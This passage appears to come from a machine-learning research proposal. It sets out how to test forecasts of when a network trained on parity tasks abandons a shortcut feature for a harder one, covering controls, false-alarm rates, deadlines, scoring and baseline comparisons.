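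The values of λ should run from about 0.6 to 1. At λ = 1, no counterexamples push the network toward the hard feature, and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove for their own model that the shortcut dominates when the correlation is strongest. Any alarm at λ = 1 should therefore count as false. But λ = 1 is too easy to be the only control, because the loss goes to zero instead of stopping at a plateau, and a detector could recognize λ = 1 from the loss alone.

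A stricter control would use the shortcut's answer as the label and flip a random 10% of the labels. A network that learns the shortcut would again stop at 90% accuracy and a loss of 0.325, as at λ = 0.9, but there would be no hard feature to discover. A measure that rises equally in both cases is responding to something other than progress on the hard feature. The control should be run many times, because zero false alarms in 15 runs still allows a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%, while zero in 60 lowers that limit to 5%.

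Accuracy on new counterexamples should determine when the shift has happened. It starts near 50%, the level expected from chance, and falls to 0% as the network learns the shortcut, so the search for the shift should begin only after that fall. The shift could then count as complete when accuracy stays above 50% for three checks in a row.

Deadlines have to depend on λ, because the gradient formula predicts a 25-fold delay at λ = 0.99, and a limit of ten times the wait without a shortcut would make most runs at that λ look like failures. If a run reaches its deadline without shifting, the score should reflect only that the wait was longer than the deadline.

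At fixed steps after the plateau starts, the forecaster would give a probability that the network shifts before the deadline and a 90% range for the date of the shift. The steps should be fixed because almost any method looks good if its errors are measured just before the shift. The score would count false alarms, missed shifts and how often the ranges contain the true date, and would favor narrower ranges when reliability is equal.

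The comparison should include baseline forecasts that use no internal measurements. One would predict the average wait in the development runs with the same λ, and another would use elapsed steps and the training loss. A measure that uses shortcut labels should also have to outperform a forecast based on the loss on counterexamples. A measure that requires knowing the hard feature, such as weight alignment, should have to outperform a forecast based on a probe fitted on balanced data.

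If a measure passed the test on parities, the same fixed rule could then be tested on images that pair a digit with a truck or a car. Networks trained on these images start to use the vehicle but often never switch to it completely, so a forecast would also have to include how far the shift will go.
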